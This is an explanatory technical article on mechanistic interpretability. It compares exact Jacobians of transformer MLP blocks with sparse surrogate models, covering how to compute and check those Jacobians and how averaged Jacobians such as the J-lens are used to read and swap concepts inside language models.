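# Exact Jacobians versus surrogate models with sparse Jacobians in interpretability

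## What a Jacobian shows about a network component, and why one might replace it

The Jacobian of a function is the table of its partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, researchers use Jacobians to describe how one part of a network transforms its inputs. They can differentiate the part itself, which gives a table that is correct only at the input where they took the derivatives and usually has no zero entries. Or they can train a simpler model to imitate the part and differentiate that model instead. Training can make most entries in the new table zero, which makes it easy to read, but the imitation makes errors and may compute its outputs differently from the original.

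Researchers need such descriptions because they have to work out what a network does from its weights and activations after training. Developers choose the procedure by which a model learns but do not have the same control over what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### The component and its Jacobian

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate: every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's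 initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Research on surrogates has concentrated on the MLP block, which in its plainest form computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

Here x is the residual stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of σ(W₁x + b) is the activation of one neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

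If y is the block's output, the Jacobian J at input x has ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. It gives a linear approximation to the block near x, so adding a small vector δ to the input changes the output by about Jδ. With ReLU neurons, the change is exactly Jδ as long as no neuron switches on or off. A Jacobian can also span many layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses Jacobians from the middle of a language model to its last layer to measure how a small change in the middle shifts the words the model is likely to produce.

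For a stream with 1,000 dimensions, the table has a million cells, and their values change from token to token. The rows and columns also may not represent anything meaningful. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the architecture doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning. In trained models, however, some coordinates do turn out to be special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

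Neurons are the obvious alternative unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active for several unrelated concepts. So researchers look for features, which are learned directions or units that are active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Features at right angles to one another, which do not overlap, also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

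The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the notation of *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), an SAE encodes an activation vector x as s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc), where φ is again a simple nonlinear function. The vector s is much longer than x, but almost all of its entries are zero. The SAE then reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping few entries of s active. The L0 is the average number of active entries per token position.

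An SAE describes what a vector contains, whereas a surrogate replaces part of the network's computation by predicting a component's output from its input. The best-known kind of surrogate, the transcoder, is a very wide MLP block in which few neurons are active at a time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the field underestimated how large a step it was to move from SAEs to surrogates. If an SAE's features make sense and reconstruct the vector, they are a valid description of it, though perhaps an awkward one. A surrogate can have sensible features and low error and still mislead, because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as sorting algorithms do, and may give different outputs on unusual inputs.

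### Four criteria

Approximation error is the difference between the surrogate's output and the component's, usually measured as a mean squared difference over a large sample of text. An exact Jacobian has no approximation error because the component isn't replaced. Surrogates' errors accumulate from layer to layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest surrogate. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

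Sparsity improves manipulability, which is how easily a person can read a description, compose it with descriptions of other layers, and edit it. Farnik and colleagues compare a Python function that has five arguments with one that has 32,000, which would be nearly impossible to reason about even if every argument had a clear name.

A surrogate is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it works by the same mechanism as the original component. Researchers mostly test this indirectly, by changing the input and checking whether the surrogate and the component respond alike. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues observe that as the change shrinks towards zero, this test becomes a comparison of Jacobians. A surrogate can match the component's outputs and still fail the test. When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add the surrogate's errors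 back in as constants, which makes every output agree exactly with the original model's. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges further away. Olah puts faithfulness ahead of simplicity because an unfaithful surrogate gives readers false beliefs about the model, whereas a needlessly complicated one takes them more effort to understand.

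A description is useful for intervention if it correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes something inside the network, and if it helps the researcher choose the change. This needs separate treatment because a description can be perfectly faithful to small changes and still be wrong about the large ones researchers often make, such as switching a feature off or doubling it.

### A component with two inputs

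A very small example is enough to pull the criteria apart. Let the component be

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is an MLP block with two inputs, two neurons and one output. As the surrogate take g(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁), which has a single neuron and ignores x₂.

At the input (2, 1) both neurons of f are on, with activations 3 and 1, and the output is 4. Raising x₁ raises both activations, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. Raising x₂ raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0. The Jacobian of f is therefore [2, 0]. The surrogate has the same output and Jacobian at this input.

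At (1, 2) the first neuron receives 3 and the second receives −1, so only the first is on. At this input, f outputs 3 and has Jacobian [1, 1], while the surrogate outputs 2 and has Jacobian [2, 0]. A small change in x₂ therefore affects f as much as the same change in x₁, but has no effect on the surrogate.

| Input | f | g | Jacobian of f | Jacobian of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | [2, 0] | [2, 0] |
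| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | [1, 1] | [2, 0] |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | [2, 0] | [2, 0] |

The error one measures in the surrogate g depends on the inputs one tests. Since f − g = ReLU(|x₂| − |x₁|), g equals f wherever |x₂| < |x₁| but is too small wherever |x₂| > |x₁|, as at (1, 2). A researcher whose data all came from the first region would measure no approximation error and identical Jacobians, and would reasonably prefer the shorter formula.

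Suppose the researcher intervenes at (1, 2) by changing x₂ from 2 to 0. The true output falls from 3 to 2, a change of −1. The exact Jacobian has a slope of 1 in x₂, so it predicts a change of −2. The surrogate predicts no change, so both predictions are off by 1, in opposite directions.

The exact Jacobian overshoots because the slope of f changes between the two inputs. As x₂ falls from 2 to 1, only the first neuron is on, and the output falls one for one with x₂. At x₂ = 1 the second neuron switches on, and from there its rise cancels the first neuron's fall. The Jacobian at (1, 2) doesn't include this effect because the second neuron is off at that point. If the researcher had lowered x₂ only to 1.5, the exact Jacobian would have correctly predicted a change of −0.5, while the surrogate would still have predicted 0. Exactness at a point therefore guarantees accuracy only for small changes,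 and how small they must be depends on how close the nearest change in slope is.

The bends may matter less in a real network than this example suggests. Farnik and colleagues studied an MLP block with one SAE on its input and another on its output, and subtracted 1 from input features whose median value was 2.5. The Jacobian closely predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of feature pairs. But they had trained the SAEs to keep the connections sparse, which also made the relation closer to linear, so the figure may not hold for edits in other coordinates.

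### Jacobian alignment

To compare two Jacobians A and B of the same shape with a single number, researchers use Jacobian alignment. Flatten each matrix into one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

alignment(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Aᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Bᵢⱼ²))

An alignment of 1 means the matrices are the same up to a positive factor, and 0 means they are at right angles. At (2, 1) the alignment of f and g is (2·2 + 0·0)/(2·2) = 1. At (1, 2) it is (1·2 + 1·0)/(√2·2), or about 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

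In practice, one averages the score over many inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used. For example, g would score 1 on data where x₂ stays small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports an alignment of about 0.3 for a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight language model from Google. That is far below 0.71, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. Two arbitrary vectors with two entries each will often have a cosine of 0.7, whereas two unrelated matrices with a million entries each will have a cosine of around 0.001 in size. An alignment of 0.3 therefore shows a real but very partial resemblance. Alignment also ignores scale. The function 20 ReLU(x₁) has an alignment of 1 with f at (2, 1) but outputs 40 there instead of 4, so alignment is of little use unless approximation error is reported with it.

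### Sparse in which coordinates?

Whether the Jacobian of f is sparse at a given input depends on the axes. With respect to x₁ and x₂, it is sparse at (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1) and dense at (1, 2). The same function can be written as f = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v), where u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. With respect to u and v, the Jacobian at the first input is [1, 1], which is dense, and at the second it is [1, 0], which is sparse.

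Skewed axes do better on these two points. With p = 2x₁ and q = x₁ + x₂, the Jacobian is [1, 0] at (2, 1) and [0, 1] at (1, 2). But f has a third slope at inputs such as (1, −2), where only its second neuron is on, and the Jacobian with respect to p and q is [1, −1]. No pair of axes reduces all three Jacobians to a single nonzero entry. Skewing the axes also changes the alignment of f and g at (1, 2) from 0.71 to 0, whereas a pure rotation would not change it. Anyone who reports sparsity or alignment therefore has to state the coordinates.

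For any single input, the singular value decomposition gives an ideal choice of axes, as Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues note in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). This standard factorisation rotates the input and output axes until the Jacobian has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Another input has a different Jacobian, so it needs different axes. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for one compromise set of axes for a whole dataset, which made the interactions sparser in two small networks but helped little in language models.

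Even with the axes settled, "few large entries" has to be defined relative to some scale. A commenter on the forum post for *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* describes a hypothetical case in which training only shrinks an MLP block's output by a constant factor. Fewer entries of the block's Jacobian then exceed any fixed threshold, so the block looks sparser although its computation has the same structure. The commenter suggests a measure that does not depend on scale, such as the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are much larger than the rest.

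A researcher who wants to describe a component can therefore use the exact Jacobian in the network's own coordinates, where it is dense, look for coordinates in which the exact Jacobian is sparse, or train a surrogate and accept some approximation error. Farnik and colleagues take the second approach by training SAEs with a penalty on the entries of the Jacobian between them. For f at (1, 2), the first approach gives [1, 1], the second gives [1, 0] with respect to u and v, and the third gives [2, 0]. Only the surrogate is inaccurate for f at this input, but it also provides a short rule, 2 ReLU(x₁), that can be applied to every other input without computing a new derivative.

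## Computing the exact Jacobian of an MLP block

An MLP block is a short chain of simple steps, so we can derive its exact Jacobian by hand with the chain rule. Most transformers rescale the residual stream vector just before passing it to the MLP block. Until the part on errors below, x stands for the rescaled vector.

### Standard and gated blocks

A standard block computes z = W₁x + b and then y = W₂σ(z). If x changes by a small vector δ, then z changes by W₁δ. Because σ acts on each number separately, the activation of neuron i changes by the slope σ′(zᵢ) times the change in zᵢ. Multiplying by W₂ gives the change in the output, so

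J = W₂ diag(σ′(z)) W₁

where diag(σ′(z)) has the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With ReLU every slope is 0 or 1, and J is just W₂W₁ without the neurons that are off. For the component f in the earlier example, W₁ has the rows [1, 1] and [1, −1], and W₂ is [1, 1]. At the input (1, 2) only the first neuron is on, and the formula gives [1, 1], as it should.

The formula is equivalent to a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes a fixed matrix, its column of W₂ times its row of W₁, and the input determines only that matrix's weight in the sum.

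Gated blocks are less tidy, and most recent models have them. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked with 13 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and all 13 use gated blocks. Such a block multiplies the input by two matrices, giving g = W_gate x and u = W_up x, and outputs

y = W_down (σ(g) ⊙ u)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In Qwen and Llama models σ is SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid of z, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Gemma models use GELU, which has a similar shape. Since x enters through both g and u, the product rule gives two terms:

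J = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

A gated neuron writes to one fixed output direction, but the input direction it responds to depends on the input. Its gradient is σ′(gᵢ)uᵢ times its row of W_gate plus σ(gᵢ) times its row of W_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these two rows are nearly orthogonal in the models they surveyed, and that when a neuron activates strongly, gᵢ is usually positive and uᵢ is positive about as often as negative. For large gᵢ, σ′(gᵢ) is close to 1 and σ(gᵢ) is close to gᵢ. If gᵢ and uᵢ also have similar magnitudes, the gradient points along the sum of the two rows when uᵢ is positive, and along the W_up row minus the W_gate row when uᵢ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of uᵢ.

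### Feature coordinates

To learn how features affect one another, one needs the Jacobian from the features of an SAE on the block's input to the features of another SAE on its output. The path between them runs through the input SAE's decoder, the block and the output SAE's encoder, so apart from the encoder's nonlinearity, the chain rule adds one matrix at each end of a standard block's Jacobian:

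J_s = W_enc W₂ diag(σ′(z)) W₁ W_dec

Here W_enc belongs to the output SAE and W_dec to the input SAE.

J_s is hard to compute because it is so large. Farnik and colleagues take 32,000 features on each side and a batch of about 1,000 tokens as typical, which gives 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion. But their SAEs use the TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 32, only 32 input features and 32 output features are active at any token. The block that connects them has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, about a million times fewer than the full Jacobian for that token.

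The rest of the table is exactly zero partly because of how Farnik and colleagues define the function. TopK holds an inactive output feature at zero, and a small change in the input leaves it there. An inactive input feature could still have a nonzero derivative, because the decoder would pass on any activation it was given. To prevent this, they apply TopK to the input features again before decoding, which leaves the activations unchanged but makes the derivative with respect to every inactive feature zero. One therefore can't infer from these zeros that switching on an inactive feature would have no effect.

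Computing the active block requires only the k active rows of W_enc and the k active columns of W_dec. It takes three matrix products: the active encoder rows times W₂, W₁ times the active decoder columns, and the product of those two results after scaling by the slopes. For a stream of 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 neurons, this takes about 260 million multiplications per token, compared with 4 billion for the full Jacobian in residual stream coordinates. Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives by working back through a calculation, would need k backward passes for the same block. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but graphics processors handle a few large products much faster than many small passes in sequence. Farnik and colleagues used the formula to train SAEs for a sparse Jacobian. On Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model, training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes,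 compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

If the SAEs are already trained, one can reduce the computation further by computing W_enc W₂ and W₁W_dec once for all features, since neither depends on the token. In this example, each of these matrices has 128 million entries and takes up about half a gigabyte in single precision. Only the last product then has to be computed for each token, which takes about 4 million multiplications.

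Farnik and colleagues implemented only the standard block and expected that extending the method to gated blocks would be fairly easy. The extension requires one more matrix product, because both W_gate and W_up have to multiply the active decoder columns. One then scales the two results by σ′(g) ⊙ u and σ(g) respectively, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the active rows of W_enc W_down.

### Jacobian-vector products

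Often one doesn't need the whole matrix. To find the effect of a small step along one direction v, it is enough to compute Jv, and for a standard block

Jv = W₂ (σ′(z) ⊙ (W₁v))

Computing Jv this way takes about as many multiplications as running the block once, or 8 million in the example above. For a gated block, Jv = W_down [σ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate v) + σ(g) ⊙ (W_up v)]. Automatic differentiation software provides this operation as a Jacobian-vector product (JVP). It also provides the vector-Jacobian product wᵀJ, which an ordinary backward pass computes.

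The choice between them depends on whether the single direction of interest is at the block's input or output. If v is the decoder direction of one input feature, Jv gives the effect of that feature on every output coordinate at once. If w is the encoder direction of one output feature, wᵀJ gives the sensitivity of that feature to every input coordinate. Forming the full matrix takes one such product per coordinate, so it is worth doing only if one needs all the entries, for instance to count how many are large.

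Several summaries of J also need only these products. Alternating between Jv and wᵀJ yields the largest singular values and their directions, and Lanczos iteration is an efficient version of this. The products can also be used to estimate the alignment between a block's Jacobian A and its surrogate's Jacobian B without writing out either matrix. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (Av)·(Bv) over many draws of v approaches ΣAᵢⱼBᵢⱼ, the numerator of the alignment. The averages of (Av)·(Av) and (Bv)·(Bv) approach the squares of the two norms in the denominator.

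### True and frozen derivatives

The derivatives so far describe how the output changes when the input changes. Researchers also compute frozen Jacobians by treating some nonlinear parts as constants during differentiation. They use these to split the output at one input into contributions that add up to that output. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use them to trace a model's prediction back to individual features.

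A single SiLU shows the difference. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 2 × 0.881 = 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 gives a straight line through the origin with slope 0.881, which matches the output exactly at z = 2. But the sigmoid rises with z, so the true slope there is 1.09. Increasing z to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109. The true slope predicts this increase to three decimal places, whereas the frozen slope predicts 0.088.

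| z | SiLU(z) | Frozen coefficient | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.881 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 |

At z = −2, the frozen coefficient even has the wrong sign. It is positive, but a small increase in z makes the output more negative.

With ReLU and no offsets, the distinction disappears because the function is piecewise linear and every piece would pass through the origin if extended. In the earlier example, multiplying the Jacobian of f at (1, 2) by the input gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is the output. Earlier work on image-denoising networks relied on this property, and Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, tried to recover it for language models by freezing whatever breaks it.

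Golden freezes three quantities: the divisor in each normalisation layer, the attention weights in each attention block, and σ(g) in each gated MLP block. The earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives the MLP formula most explicitly. With σ(g) held constant while u still varies with the input, the block's frozen Jacobian is W_down diag(σ(g)) W_up, which is the true Jacobian without its gate term.

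That term can be the larger of the two. A SiLU neuron with g = 2 and u = 3 has activation SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Its true gradient is 3.27 times the gate row plus 1.76 times the up row, and the frozen gradient keeps only the up-row term. If the rows are orthogonal and have equal length, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.47.

With all three kinds of constant in place, the whole network from the tokens' initial vectors to the final output vector reduces to y = Σ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ, with one frozen matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token. Golden tested this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest of which was Qwen 3 14B. In double precision, the relative error of the rebuilt output was below 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same inputs gave a result far from the output. In the earlier version, errors were about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, as expected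 from rounding error. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. For longer prompts, Golden used Lanczos iteration on Gemma 3 4B to compute the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens.

This precision follows from the construction, so it is weak evidence about how the model works. Many matrices map a given x to a given y, and yxᵀ/‖x‖² does so for any network. In a gated block, one could equally freeze u and the sigmoid and keep g live, which gives W_down diag(sigmoid(g) ⊙ u) W_gate. For the neuron above, this puts a weight of 2.64 on the gate row, and 2.64 × 2 is again 5.28. Both frozen matrices are exact, but one attributes the activation entirely to the up row and the other entirely to the gate row. The attribution therefore depends partly on what the researcher chose to freeze.

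Golden's main findings come from the singular value decomposition of the matrices, which pairs input directions with output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions correspond to candidate next words such as "most" and "first". The leading input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt. One pair is much stronger than the rest, which Golden measured by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank equals 1 if there is only one pair. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions computed at early layers were unintelligible,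 while those at later layers corresponded to words about bridges and highways, and included the predicted word only later still.

The top output direction matches the predicted word, which is not very surprising. If a matrix has one dominant pair and supplies most of the output, that pair's output direction has to lie close to the output. The weaker pairs are more informative. For the phrase "The broken", one weaker pair in Qwen 3 corresponded to Chinese words for breakable things such as a vase, a window and a necklace.

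In a pilot, Golden also used the matrices for steering. Golden computed one at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to other prompts and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. But the paper shows only three examples, and a matrix with one dominant pair of singular vectors sends nearly every input to the same output direction, so much of the effect may come from simply adding a fixed vector.

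The map does not show how the model would respond to a different input. Golden points out that it holds only at the input used to compute it, and would be very different a short distance away. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are always words from a fixed vocabulary and there is little need to explore the space between them. That is reasonable for describing a prediction the model has already made. But replacing even one word changes the gates, the attention weights and the normalisation, so a new map is needed, and researchers who intervene on internal activations do move through the space between words.

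Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, also distinguish frozen Jacobians from true ones, because frozen Jacobians cannot characterise a model's sensitivity to perturbations. They computed true Jacobians for whole layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and they too found a strong narrowing. The product of the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers had an effective rank, a count of the directions that matter, of about 7 out of 4,096. The low dimensionality that Golden reports is therefore probably not a by-product of freezing, although the two studies used different measures and mostly different models.

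### A finite-difference check, and the errors it catches

An incorrect Jacobian usually looks as plausible as a correct one. Because an MLP block's input and output have the same number of dimensions, even a transposed Jacobian has the right shape. The remedy is to compare J with what the block actually does. Pick a random direction v and a small step h, run the block twice, and compute

D = (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

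The relative error ‖D − Jv‖/‖Jv‖ then measures how closely D matches Jv. A few random directions are enough, since only a very unusual error in J would leave Jv unchanged for all of them.

It is best to try several step sizes h. For a smooth σ, making h ten times smaller should make the error about a hundred times smaller, until rounding error dominates. For SiLU at z = 2, a step of 0.1 gives 1.0905 against a true slope of 1.0908, and a step of 0.01 agrees to five decimal places. The frozen coefficient differs from these estimates by about 0.21, however small the step. An error that levels off like this, well above rounding error, means the formula is wrong or the code computes a different derivative from the one intended. A common cause is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant that was left in the code by mistake.

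The check should use double precision and a step of around 10⁻⁵ times the length of x. Many models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, a step this small is lost to rounding, and D is zero or noise.

**Differentiating at the reconstructed input.** The slopes of the neurons may differ between the true input x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. Suppose the true input to f is (1, 1.1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (1.1, 1). The second neuron is off at the true input and on at the reconstruction, so the Jacobian changes from [1, 1] to [2, 0], while the output changes only from 2.1 to 2.2. A Jacobian computed at x̂ will pass the finite-difference check around x̂ and fail it around x. Farnik and colleagues take the slopes at x̂ in their derivation, but in training they ran the MLP block on x, because running it on x̂ changed the output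 SAE's training data every time the input SAE changed and made training unstable. They also consider the true input more faithful to the model. To differentiate at the true input, one can write x as W_dec s + b_dec + e, where e is the SAE's reconstruction error, and hold e constant. The derivative of x with respect to the features s is still W_dec, and the block receives its true input.

**Leaving out normalisation.** If one wants the effect of a change in the residual stream itself, the Jacobian has to include the rescaling before the block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides x by its root mean square r and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Writing γ for the weights, its true Jacobian is

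(1/r) diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix and x is now the vector before rescaling. The last factor removes any change along x itself, because making the whole vector longer doesn't alter the normalised result. Without this matrix, Jv is too large or too small by a factor of about r if the learned weights are close to 1. There is also a quick test that needs no finite differences, which is to multiply the Jacobian by the input at which one computed it. For a block without offsets, the result shows which matrix one has:

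| Matrix | Product with its input |
|---|---|
| True Jacobian, normalisation included | about 0 |
| Frozen Jacobian | the output y |
| True Jacobian of a ReLU block, normalisation left out | the output y |
| True Jacobian of a gated block, normalisation left out | often about 2y |

The factor of 2 arises because a strongly active gated neuron is nearly a product of two linear functions of x, so its output grows with the square of the norm of x.

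Gemma 3 models also normalise the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to divide by the normalisation layer's learned weights to make a transcoder's directions comparable with the neurons' directions. More generally, two Jacobians are comparable only if they are taken between the same two points in the network.

An MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so if the block's Jacobian is J, the Jacobian from the stream before the block to the stream after it is I + J. Confusing the two can change one's conclusions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how far the leading input and output directions of each layer's Jacobian overlap, on a scale where a symmetric matrix scores 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap rose from about 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one, but it stayed below about 0.20 at every depth when they subtracted the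 identity. The high overlap came from the stream passing through unchanged, so it doesn't show that late layers mostly stretch the stream along fixed directions.

One can compute an MLP block's Jacobian from a single position's vector, but a whole layer's Jacobian also depends on the other positions through attention. Fernando and Guitchounts passed only the last token's vector through a copy of each layer, so the attention block's input didn't include the other positions. Their derivatives are exact for that one-token input, but not for the layer as it ran on the original text. A finite-difference check on the isolated copy would pass, so catching the problem requires perturbing the vector inside the full model, with the rest of the text in place.

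In feature coordinates, a correct Jacobian can also fail the check when a step changes which features are active. Farnik and colleagues saw this when they tested large steps. In one layer of Pythia-70m, about 2% of feature pairs had a Jacobian entry near zero but showed a large change in the output feature. These output features were typically close to the point where they switch off, and the step pushed them across it. Reducing h until the same features are active on both sides of the step separates these cases from mistakes in the formula.

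## Summarising exact Jacobians over many inputs

An exact Jacobian describes a component at one input. To say something general about the component, one has to combine the Jacobians from many inputs, and the simplest way is to average each entry:

J̄ = (1/N) Σ J(xₙ)

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), averaging can hide the effect of x₂. The Jacobian is [1, 1] at (1, 2) and [1, −1] at (1, −2), so the mean is [1, 0]. The effect of x₂ is as large as that of x₁ at both inputs, but its sign flips, so it averages to zero. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that f does not depend on x₂, and would mispredict the effect of any small edit to x₂ at either input.

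The mean is still the best single matrix in one sense, because no other fixed matrix has a smaller average squared distance to the individual Jacobians. How much it leaves out follows from

average of ‖J(xₙ)‖² = ‖J̄‖² + average of ‖J(xₙ) − J̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example the left side is 2 and ‖J̄‖² is 1, so the mean retains half of the total. Anyone who reports a mean Jacobian can report this share with it at little extra cost.

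The mean Jacobian of a standard ReLU MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per neuron, where each weight is the fraction of inputs on which that neuron is on. A neuron that is on at 1% of tokens therefore has a weight of 0.01, even if it dominates the output at those tokens.

Averaging probably loses more information for gated blocks than for ungated ones. The weight on a neuron's gate row changes sign with u, which is positive about as often as negative when the neuron is strongly active. If the positive and negative values are also similar in size, the gate terms mostly cancel in the mean. The mean is then close to W_down diag(σ(g)) W_up with σ(g) averaged over inputs, which is the average of Golden's frozen Jacobians.

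Other summaries avoid this cancellation. *JLD* (2026), a paper on image models, averages JᵀJ, in which opposite signs do not cancel. For the two inputs above, this average is the identity matrix, so x₁ and x₂ count equally. A single set of directions chosen this way for all images captured a median of only 5.0% less sensitivity than directions chosen separately for each image. However, JᵀJ measures how strongly the output responds to each input direction, but not which outputs change or whether they rise or fall. Another option is to average within groups of similar inputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and computes a mean Jacobian for each. If (1, 2) and (1, −2) were in different clusters, their derivatives would not cancel.

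### The Jacobian lens

The best-known use of a mean Jacobian is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation in the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Suppose the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, written h_ℓ,t, changes slightly. The change passes through the later layers, and attention also carries it to later positions. Its first-order effect on the final vector at position t′ is the matrix ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t. The J-lens averages this matrix over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a set of texts:

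J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h_ℓ, one computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and converts the final vector into a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. A pass can start from every position at once and sum the effects, so it covers all the later positions together. They computed true derivatives, which include changes in the attention weights. A variant with frozen attention weights gave similar results and sometimes had larger effects in interventions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the derivatives stop one layer before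 the end because the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

The J-lens multiplies the whole activation by J_ℓ, whereas a Jacobian usually multiplies a small change. A linear approximation to the final vector would also need a constant term, which the J-lens omits. Its word list therefore predicts the next token poorly. The list ranks the tokens that the activation would tend to make more likely, now or later, in an average context.

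Each token's row of W_U J_ℓ is also a direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. (Matching the ranking exactly also requires the learned weights of the final normalisation, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes.) These vectors can be used to edit a concept as well as read it.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an average over unrelated texts reveals anything about a particular prompt. They used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the J-lens list at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

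To find out whether the model uses this direction, they exchanged it for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, give the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to the activation h. The edit swaps the two coordinates and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged:

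h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Making this swap at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

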